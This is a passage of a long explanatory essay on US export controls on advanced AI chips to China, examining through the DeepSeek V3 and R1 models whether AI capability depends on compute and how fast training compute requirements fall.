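# Chip export controls and the assumption that AI progress depends on computing power

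## What do the US chip controls restrict, and what do they assume?

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a license before shipping China the most advanced AI chips or the machines used to make them. For most of that time, officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. The controls are meant to hold back China's most capable AI, especially AI useful to its military. They rest on the assumption that developers who are short of hardware will build weaker systems, or build them later. People began to dispute that assumption publicly in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released a model broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, built on a base model that had apparently cost very little to train.

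### Compute, chips and the firms that make them

Compute is the processing work used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. People also use the word for the stock of chips that can do this work.

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training or running it mostly consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how the graphics processing unit, or GPU, became the main chip for this work. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video games, which requires the same simple operation on many numbers at once, as matrix multiplication does. The American company Nvidia then adapted its GPUs to AI. In 2016 it began placing stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth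 memory or HBM, beside the processor so that the processor would spend less time waiting for data. In 2017 it added circuits that only do matrix arithmetic. "AI chip" and "accelerator" both mean a processor of this kind, whether from Nvidia or from a rival such as Huawei, whose Ascend is the main Chinese alternative.

Developers use compute at several stages. The first is pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the training software adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

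In January 2025 US officials set 10^26 training operations as the threshold at which a model is powerful enough to control. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a well-run training job might use 40 percent of that capacity. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days. The chips and their supporting equipment would fill a large building and draw perhaps 40 megawatts.

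Few firms can supply advanced AI chips or the machines and memory they require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography scanners, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and a handful of American and Japanese firms make most of the other advanced machines. Taiwan's TSMC buys the machines and runs the factories. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories, and TSMC makes its best ones on a process tailored to them. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The finished chips go into data centers, many of which belong to cloud companies that rent out computing by the hour. A developer can therefore rent the use of chips in another country, which has caused a good deal of trouble for the US officials who wrote the controls.

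### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, issued the first package of controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send China chips above set performance levels, computers containing them, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and certain chipmaking equipment. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. The package included "foreign direct product" rules, under which the United States claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology. Without these rules, the controls would have missed most of the restricted chips, because they are made in Taiwan. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), describes the package as a "chokepoint" strategy, meaning that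 it targets stages of the supply chain that few firms control and that a government can therefore close. The firm counts four chokepoints in the 2022 rules: chips, chipmaking equipment, the parts for that equipment, and design software.

The 2022 limits covered a chip only if both its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips were high, so Nvidia soon slowed the links and kept selling to China. CSIS reports in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, based on interviews with former officials, that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but did not act on it until October 2023. The revised rules dropped the link-speed test and required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, including sales to its subsidiaries in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced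 Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more equipment to the list of controlled items and restricted 140 more entities.

The most ambitious rule, known as the "diffusion rule", followed in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargo remained barred. Each other country, including Israel, Singapore and several NATO members, received an allowance for 2025 to 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, with separate arrangements for approved data centers. The Bureau also controlled the unpublished weights of the most advanced models for the first time. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* records that the Trump administration moved to rescind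 the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and promised a replacement without giving a date. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* describes May 2026 guidance in which the Bureau confirmed that the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered firms abroad still applied.

The controls have since been both tightened and loosened. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau has reviewed exports of the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The rule requires the chips to be tested in the United States, and a 25 percent tariff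 applies when they enter the country for that testing, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

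### What officials said the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave military reasons for the controls. In the 2022 rule, it wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. It applied the controls to the whole country because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins civilian research to the defense industry, makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. In the second version, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau tied the controls more closely to AI. It wrote that advanced models "trained on advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) could improve weapons and surveillance, and that China wanted such models in order to surpass the United States militarily.

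Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, described a broader purpose in a speech to a technology conference (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", on which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but that for advanced logic and memory chips it "must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also said the restrictions placed on Russia earlier that year had proved that export controls could harm an adversary as well as prevent a sale.

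Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years. If the export ceiling stays fixed while the fastest chips improve at that pace, the buyer's disadvantage grows about sevenfold in four years. A sliding scale keeps the disadvantage about the same because the ceiling rises with the fastest chips.

Sullivan's speech was about a lead in chips and did not argue that this would produce a lead in AI. The diffusion rule came closer to making that argument. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that training compute was "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance (quoted by Gibson Dunn). In the Bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the purpose was to keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries.

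### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI progress might in principle target inputs other than compute. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, bases the usual case for targeting compute on three properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, excludable because a government can stop a chip from reaching a buyer, and quantifiable because one can count chips and operations.

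The alternatives do especially badly on the second property. Much of the text that models learn from is on the public internet. Researchers publish many of their algorithms, which competitors can then use. Talent moves between countries, but a country can only refuse to train or employ foreigners, which does little against a rival that trains its own. DeepSeek's technical staff appear to have studied and worked almost entirely in China, according to CSIS. Sullivan therefore planned to attract talent. Finished models are a better target, at least in theory, but a model is a file that anyone with a copy can send around the world in moments.

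The United States restricted chips because they were the input it could control, which is not evidence that chips matter most. The two ideas are often presented together, perhaps because chips are so often compared to nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens AI chips to uranium, which states learned to track and withhold, and applies the lesson mainly to terrorists and small pariah states. The comparison works well for control but poorly for quantity. A bomb requires a minimum amount of fissile material, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute behind a given AI capability, and the amount needed has been falling for years.

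According to Ansari, the controls assume that someone can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it is shipped on through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power or linking many weaker chips. In Ansari's assessment, the export rules themselves provide none of these abilities.

### The argument as a chain

Put together, the case for the controls has four links:

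1. The capability of AI systems depends on compute.
2. Compute on the necessary scale depends on advanced chips.
3. The United States and its allies can deny China those chips.
4. The lead that results lasts long enough to matter.

The case for the controls does not require any link to be perfect. They may still delay China's progress in AI even if it gets some chips or builds tolerable ones. But weaknesses compound across the four links, so a policy that is fairly sound at each may achieve rather little overall. The links also fail for different reasons, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating news about one as news about all.

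The first link allows for sources of progress other than compute. Officials wrote in the preamble to the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that they expected further improvement as developers increased both "the scale and efficiency of their models". CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that computing resources grow 4.6 times a year and that better algorithms add a gain of 3 times a year. Together, these multiply effective compute by 13.8 each year. Effective compute is physical compute adjusted for how much more each operation achieves than in a base year. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for a little under three fifths of that growth, a large share that still leaves plenty of room for developers who are good at improving algorithms. The diffusion rule also let performance override the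 compute threshold, by exempting closed models above the 10^26 mark that were weaker than the best model whose weights were public.

An efficiency gain directly affects this first link. Suppose a new training method needs half the operations for the same result. The run that took 29,000 H100s for 100 days now takes 14,500 over the same period, and a developer who could not manage the old run may manage the new one. The owner of 29,000 chips can also use the method to train a better model than before. Everyone who has the method gets more capability from each chip, but this alone does not determine who gains more.

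Whether efficiency gains reduce the advantage of better chips depends on the kind of gain. Some methods reduce the traffic between chips or tolerate less precise numbers, which makes less advanced chips more useful. Others save operations equally on all chips, so they don't change how the chips rank.

The third link depends on borders, factories and law. Better algorithms don't affect whether customs officers catch smuggled chips, though they do reduce how many chips have to be smuggled. US policy choices matter more to this link than algorithms do. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that easing the controls around the H200 would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times, a bigger change than most years of research bring.

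The fourth link involves time, and falling compute requirements weaken it the most. If a developer has a fixed stock of chips, smaller than the leader's by a factor of G, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the developer will match today's leading model after about log G / log r years. With a tenth of the leader's compute and Epoch's threefold yearly gain, that takes about two years. If requirements fell tenfold a year, it would take one. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the developer learns every new method immediately, and it leaves out both growth in the developer's own chip stock and the leader's progress in the meantime. Still, it shows why the same controls can look strong to someone who cares about relative position and weak to someone who fears a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, which is just as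 dangerous two years later.

Officials have rarely said how long a lead the controls should preserve. The diffusion rule implied a figure for the middle tier, countries on tolerable terms with Washington, because it limited approved data-center operators there to clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the Bureau thought the most advanced models would need. For China, the stated goal remained Sullivan's, as large a lead as possible, which doesn't define when the policy would have failed.

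### Three ways to be short of compute

An activity is compute-bound when more compute would bring more progress than more of any other input. Either training a model or the research behind it can be compute-bound without the other being so, though people apply the term to "AI" in general.

For a single training run, the question is whether a larger run would produce a better model with the available data and methods. The size of a run is measured in total operations, and the 10^26 threshold is a limit of this kind. The widely reported cost of DeepSeek's model also describes a single run, since it covered only the final one.

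Before a laboratory commits to a large training run, it tests many ideas on smaller ones. Most of these ideas fail, and the cost of testing them is not included in any product's training cost. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, whom CSIS quotes, calls the final run alone "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". For research, the relevant measure is how many experiments a laboratory's whole stock of chips can support over a year or more. A laboratory might have enough hardware to repeat someone else's successful run but too little to discover the next improvement, in which case it would follow closely but seldom lead. Whether discovery needs so much hardware is contested. If good ideas come mainly from good researchers, the controls limit research less than their supporters hope.

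Chips are also needed for serving, which means running a finished model for the people and programs that use it. Running ten times as many AI agents takes about ten times as many chips, unless each agent comes to need less computing power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on both the capability of a country's AI systems and the number of chips it has to run them, since a large population of capable agents would amount to a workforce. A country short of chips could have an excellent model but be unable to use it across its economy or armed forces.

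The emphasis in the official reasons for the controls has shifted from running AI systems to training them. The uses that the Bureau described in 2022, such as military planning and mass surveillance, mostly involve running systems. By 2025, the emphasis was on where the largest training runs take place. A cheap training run in China would matter much more to the 2025 purpose than to the earlier one, because an army would still need chips to run AI in every headquarters.

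## What did DeepSeek achieve, and why did people draw opposite conclusions from it?

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng cofounded in 2015 and that trades using AI. High-speed traders make money by saving fractions of a second, so they tend to hire engineers skilled at getting the most out of hardware. High-Flyer had also acquired more than 10,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100, by mid-2022, a few months before the first controls, according to a Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as a research laboratory. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in January 2025.

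DeepSeek published the weights of both models, along with detailed papers. Most people debating the controls therefore accept the same technical facts but disagree about what they imply.

### What V3 cost to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion are used to process any one token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text using 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia sold to China under the 2022 rules. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, nearly all of them in a pretraining run of just under two months. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the famous total of $5.576 million.

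A rule of thumb converts this into operations. For each token, every active weight requires about six operations: a multiplication and an addition to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how the weight should change. For V3, that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

or about a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in the diffusion rule. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later paper by the company's engineers, count 250 billion operations per token, for a slightly higher total of 3.7 × 10^24.

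The reported chip-hours are plausible. They imply that each H800 performed about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second during pretraining, roughly a third of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for a large run. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, accepts the figure for the sake of argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He notes that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

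DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to leading American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a range of standard tests. It also reported that V3 was slightly behind Claude on software engineering and behind GPT-4o on factual questions in English. Amodei thought Claude remained much better at real-world coding.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses all its weights on every token. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of weights with 257 small ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores the other 256 on how well they suit each token and uses only the best eight. As a result, V3 uses about 5.5 percent of its weights on each token. V3 is larger than the largest version of Llama 3.1, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion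 weights, but needs about a tenth of the computation. Zhao and colleagues put the figures at 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model.

Some experts are selected more often than others, so the chips that hold them fall behind while the other chips sit idle. Engineers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small adjustment that affected only whether the model selected it. After each training step, the software lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

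A second method reduces the memory needed to run the model. A model uses earlier tokens to generate each new one, and it stores two lists of numbers for each token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. V3 has 128 "attention heads", components that each process the earlier text in a different way, and storing keys and values for all of them would take 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek trained the model to compress these into 576 numbers and recover what it needs from them. At two bytes per number over 61 layers, V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama, which uses a simpler way of saving space, needs 516. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, V3 needs roughly 9 gigabytes and Llama 66. This method mainly makes the model cheaper to run, so it does little to explain the $5.576 million training figure.

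DeepSeek also did most of the matrix arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range of values. If engineers scale a large table of numbers so that its biggest entry fits, many of the small entries round to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, of 128 for the data passing through the model, so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long series of 8-bit products. In a test with sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 terms, and it kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. On two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error with 16-bit training.

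The last of the main savings dealt with the H800's slower links between chips in the same server, which Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. V3 spreads each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly travel between chips. DeepSeek found that this took about as long as the calculations. Chips that calculated and communicated in turn would have been idle about half the time, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that splits the work into small batches and has the chips calculate on one batch while the data for another is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slower network between servers once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on. On each chip, 20 of the 132 processing units handle communication instead of calculating.

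Of these methods, only the scheduling and the four-server limit are mainly responses to export controls. They make up for slow links, and recover at most a factor of about two. Mixture of experts and the compressed memory would be useful on any chip, and 8-bit arithmetic works on any chip with the right circuits. A company with all the H100s it wanted would have found the tenfold reduction in operations relative to Llama just as attractive.

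### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek stated plainly that its figure leaves out its earlier experiments, which were substantial. To test a single technique, 8-bit training, it trained a model about the size of V2, V3's predecessor, on roughly a trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues put V2 at 155 billion operations per token. At that rate, one such run takes about 4 percent of the compute used to train V3, and the 16-bit run needed for comparison takes the same amount again.

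The figure also leaves out salaries and data, and it counts an assumed rent for the chips instead of their purchase price. It does include fine-tuning after pretraining, at 5,000 chip-hours or $10,000 in DeepSeek's cost table, although CSIS lists this as an omission. In that stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on outputs from an early model in the R1 series, whose cost is presumably not included in the total.

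Estimates of DeepSeek's whole chip stock come from outsiders. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (January 2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and had ordered many more of the slower H20s. It put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some for trading. CSIS gives SemiAnalysis' fuller count as 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, and its count may include H20s that were still on order.

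Even the better-supported parts of this estimate make the final run look small. Ten thousand H800s can supply about 88 million chip-hours in a year, more than thirty times what V3's official training used.

Nobody could legally sell the H100s in the estimate to China, so if DeepSeek had any, someone had smuggled them or otherwise broken the rules. DeepSeek claims to have used H800s, and the analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, finds this credible because so many of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow links. Those methods are good evidence that DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, but they don't rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

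### R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

R1 began with V3's base model, to which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning. It first trained a version called R1-Zero, without giving it any human examples of how to reason. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct. The training method, group relative policy optimization, then compared each answer's score with the average for the group:

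advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer receives a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the weights to make answers with positive values more likely. As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer answers and checked its own work more often. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its answers were hard to read and tended to mix Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 using some example solutions and further rounds of training.

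A later version of the company's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper gives the cost as $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's. R1-Zero took 101,000 H800-hours, the example data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000, all priced at $2 an hour. The total excludes the base model, without which the method would have had little to work on, and preliminary experiments with a smaller model on A100s. Amodei had guessed in January that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". He argued that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a million dollars could buy huge gains, and that several companies could briefly produce similar models before spending on this stage rose as well.

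On January 27, 2025, a week after R1's release, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia's shares fell 16.86 percent. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in history, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that shares in the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19 percent, TSMC's American-listed shares more than 15 percent and ASML's shares nearly 8 percent.

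Nvidia's share price fell because investors feared that AI developers would need fewer chips. Investors had learned little that day about what the models cost to train, since DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month earlier and had not yet published R1's. Amodei called the fall "baffling", and by March Nvidia had recovered most of the loss. The share price reflects expected demand for chips worldwide, which cheaper models could raise or lower whether or not the export controls were working.

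### The case that the controls had failed

Critics of the controls made two arguments that depend on nearly opposite facts. One was that China still obtained the chips it needed, and the other was that it did not and that the shortage made its engineers better.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* describes an active black market in controlled chips and the ease of using chips in other countries over the internet, but argues that the more fundamental problem is that "scarcity fosters innovation". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2025) argued in Project Syndicate that restrictions meant to slow China "had the opposite effect" by encouraging innovations that Chinese firms would use to challenge American technology giants. The Diplomat (2025) accepted that the controls had created serious bottlenecks but suggested that without the controls, Chinese companies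 might have copied the American approach of enormous capital spending.

The best evidence for Zhang's view is in the V3 report. DeepSeek wrote its own low-level code to control how H800s exchange data, and used 15 percent of each chip's processing units for this communication instead of computation. A company that could buy H100s would have had much less reason to do so. Engineers who learn these skills under pressure keep them if they later get better chips.

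Testing whether chip scarcity makes laboratories more efficient would require comparing how much laboratories with many chips and laboratories with few get out of training runs of the same size. American companies publish too little for outsiders to do that. According to CSIS, US firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's methods and kept them secret, while others were new. The earlier US discoveries are evidence against the idea that scarcity was necessary, and the existence of new methods doesn't prove that scarcity was the cause.

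In a statement carried by Business Standard, Nvidia praised DeepSeek for using computing power that was "fully export control compliant" and said that serving DeepSeek's users would require more Nvidia chips, which the company had an obvious interest in selling. The statement supports the view, held by many supporters of tighter controls, that the rules had allowed too much through.

Some members of Congress went further and blamed Nvidia. In a January 2026 letter, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), wrote that company records showed Nvidia's staff helping DeepSeek train efficiently on H800s. If so, American companies can also weaken hardware limits by providing engineering support. But the two passages Moolenaar quotes on V3's efficiency match DeepSeek's own technical report word for word, and they don't show how much of the gain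 was due to Nvidia.

### The case that DeepSeek changed little

Defenders of the controls replied first that models get cheaper to train all the time. Amodei estimated that the cost of training to a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. By his estimate, a year of ordinary progress would make a Chinese model three to four times cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. V3 was also somewhat weaker than those models, which he generously counted as another factor of two, so a model about eight times cheaper would be on trend.

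Eight times V3's reported cost is about $45 million, so V3 beat the trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $60 million and fell short of it if Sonnet cost $30 million. Amodei knew the number but disclosed only that it was "a few $10M's", and he concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". Readers have to take that on trust, along with the fourfold annual rate, which he called a guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was only 1.68 times a year. At that rate, V3 would have been well ahead of schedule even if Sonnet had cost only $30 million. An independent measurement of how fast compute requirements fall would settle the point. Amodei's more modest claim, that American companies had not spent billions to train comparable models, holds either way, so the popular comparison of $6 million with billions was wrong.

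Amodei and CSIS were surprised that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings. This matters for export controls even if V3 was exactly on trend, because it undermines any hope that China would lag in algorithms as well as in chips.

The second reply was that V3 resulted from the 2022 rules and that nobody could yet judge the 2023 ones. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, points out that DeepSeek had acquired its A100s before any restrictions and trained V3 on H800s, which the government had allowed by mistake and barred in October 2023. CSIS traces the mistake to officials' assumption that Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip for China. But Nvidia builds its chips with electrical fuses that let it disable faulty parts, and by blowing fuses on finished A100s it could reduce their link speed to the legal limit. The H800 took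 only minor redesign. In the following year, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

Lin and Heim's point about timing is strong, but they overstate it slightly. They argue that if officials had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which calculate 6.7 times more slowly. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year instead of two months, but on the 30,000 H20s in SemiAnalysis's count it would have taken about four weeks, assuming DeepSeek could run so many together efficiently. A limit on each chip's speed does little to prevent a training run of this size unless something also limits the number of chips.

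Amodei's argument for the controls was about quantity. He expected AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, and he thought only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many. He reasoned that a country can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but hardly a hundred billion dollars' worth. The controls were never aimed at holdings as small as DeepSeek's tens of thousands of chips. If he is right, we can learn almost nothing from V3 about whether the controls will work. The weakness of his argument is that it depends on the most important capabilities staying expensive, and V3 showed how quickly the cost of a capability can fall.

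In his CSIS report, Gregory Allen answers Zhang directly. He argues that every leading laboratory was already trying to save compute, and that High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. In his view, China's progress should be compared with the progress it would have made with free access to chips. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the center that published the report, said of DeepSeek that with more compute, "God knows how capable they would be." Allen's other argument doesn't depend on DeepSeek's efficiency. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every chip it didn't sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one.

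Lin and Heim also object that if having less compute produced better innovation, small startups would lead the field, and they don't. This refutes the idea that more scarcity is always better. But a laboratory with 20,000 good chips and a strong team could still gain something from being unable to buy 200,000.

### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Defenders of the export controls also contradicted one another about whether DeepSeek was short of chips. Amodei argued that its success was unsurprising because it had plenty, perhaps a half to a third as many as the major American companies, and was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than they were. Allen, Lin and Heim argued that the controls were working because DeepSeek was badly short of chips.

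Liang's statements favor the second description. In a July 2024 interview, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". As a Chinese founder, he had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. However, the interview came five months before V3, so a critic could reply that DeepSeek then solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues, including Liang, provide better evidence in a paper that appeared after both models. They describe a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips and report that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek deployed just over 2,000.

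CSIS also cites a remark by Liang that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power for the same results, and takes him to mean the disadvantage of using H800s. V3 makes that reading doubtful, because the H800 probably increased the computing power needed to train it by much less than a factor of two. DeepSeek ran nearly all of the communication between chips at the same time as computation, so the H800's slow links caused little delay. The chips reached about a third of their peak speed, not far from what engineers expect of H100s.

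Much of the contradiction disappears when the different uses of chips are considered separately. DeepSeek had enough chips for a final training run of V3's size but, according to Liang, fewer than it wanted for research. It also seems to have had too few to serve its users. After R1 made the company famous, its service suffered outages and it temporarily stopped accepting new accounts. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of computing capacity far more likely. DeepSeek's later reopening of registrations fits CSIS's explanation, although there is no direct proof of either.

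A calculation by Zhao and colleagues suggests that better hardware would have helped DeepSeek most with serving the model to users. When V3 answers a question, each token has to travel to experts on many chips and back before the next one can begin. On DeepSeek's network, the links alone limit the speed to about 67 tokens a second for each user. Nvidia's GB200 system, which joins 72 chips by much faster links, would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200, though nobody had tested that figure. Still, DeepSeek's most important saving, the use of many small experts, reduces the amount of calculation needed and makes fast connections between chips more valuable. Nvidia had removed those fast connections to comply with the 2022 rules.

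### Rhodium's middle position

The research firm Rhodium Group agreed with the defenders about compute and with the critics about several other things. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from early 2025, identifies five assumptions behind American policy at the time:

1. Controls on chips and equipment will hold back Chinese chipmaking and widen the American lead in hardware.
2. The United States can largely confine Chinese AI companies to their home market.
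3. It can use its dominance in chips and cloud services to make other countries dependent on it and set the terms of their access.
4. It can protect investments of billions of dollars in advanced models from rivals who copy the results.
5. Demand for electricity will grow exponentially along with demand for AI.

The claim that capability depends on compute does not appear in any of the five, and Rhodium thought DeepSeek had changed little on that point. It argued that better algorithms complement large amounts of compute, and that developers outside China would use the new methods to build bigger models.

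R1 did much more damage to the second and fourth assumptions. OpenAI had introduced its reasoning model, o1, only four months earlier. DeepSeek now gave away a comparable model, explained how to train it, and charged about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for its hosted version. A company in Brazil or Indonesia could run R1 on the chips it already had, without buying anything from China that the United States could block. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also copied from it, but the fourth assumption was doubtful even if DeepSeek had not.

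On the first assumption, Rhodium wrote that the "jury is still out". Chinese factories could still make fairly advanced chips with older lithography machines, and Japan and the Netherlands still allowed their companies to service those machines. Rhodium also described a test that both sides could accept. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, had begun to reach American data centers in late 2024, and Rhodium expected it to dominate outside China by 2026. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that the effect of the controls would become clearer as Blackwell spread. Amodei likewise expected the next generation of clusters to greatly widen the gap between DeepSeek's chip stock and those of American companies. If Chinese models still kept pace through 2026, defenders of the controls could no longer attribute that to chips bought before the loopholes closed.

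## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Amodei's judgment that DeepSeek-V3 was "on-trend at best" depended on a guess that the cost of training to a given capability falls about fourfold a year. Researchers have measured how fast the required compute falls in several ways, and their central estimates range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Some of the spread comes from poor data, and much of the rest comes from researchers measuring different things.

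### Efficiency and effective compute

Suppose that reaching some capability took F₀ training operations in a base year and takes F(t) operations t years later. Algorithmic efficiency, relative to the base year, is the ratio of the two:

A(t) = F₀ / F(t).

If the requirement falls by the same factor r every year, then A(t) = r^t and F(t) = F₀ / r^t. This gives a formula for effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × A(t).

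A run of 10^25 operations, using methods six times as efficient as those of the base year, therefore counts as 6 × 10^25 base-year operations. The term "algorithmic" is used loosely here, because A(t) covers everything in the training recipe, including how the text is chosen and cleaned. A(t) excludes the price of chips, which also falls, so the dollar cost of a capability falls faster than these rates.

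The formula for effective compute and most of the estimates below assume that a better method multiplies the effective compute of every run by the same factor, whatever the run's size. There is now decent evidence against this assumption.

### From threefold to sixfold

The oldest widely used estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compares how accurately language models predicted text, using 103 models built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and 127 built on other designs. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a given accuracy fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold in total.

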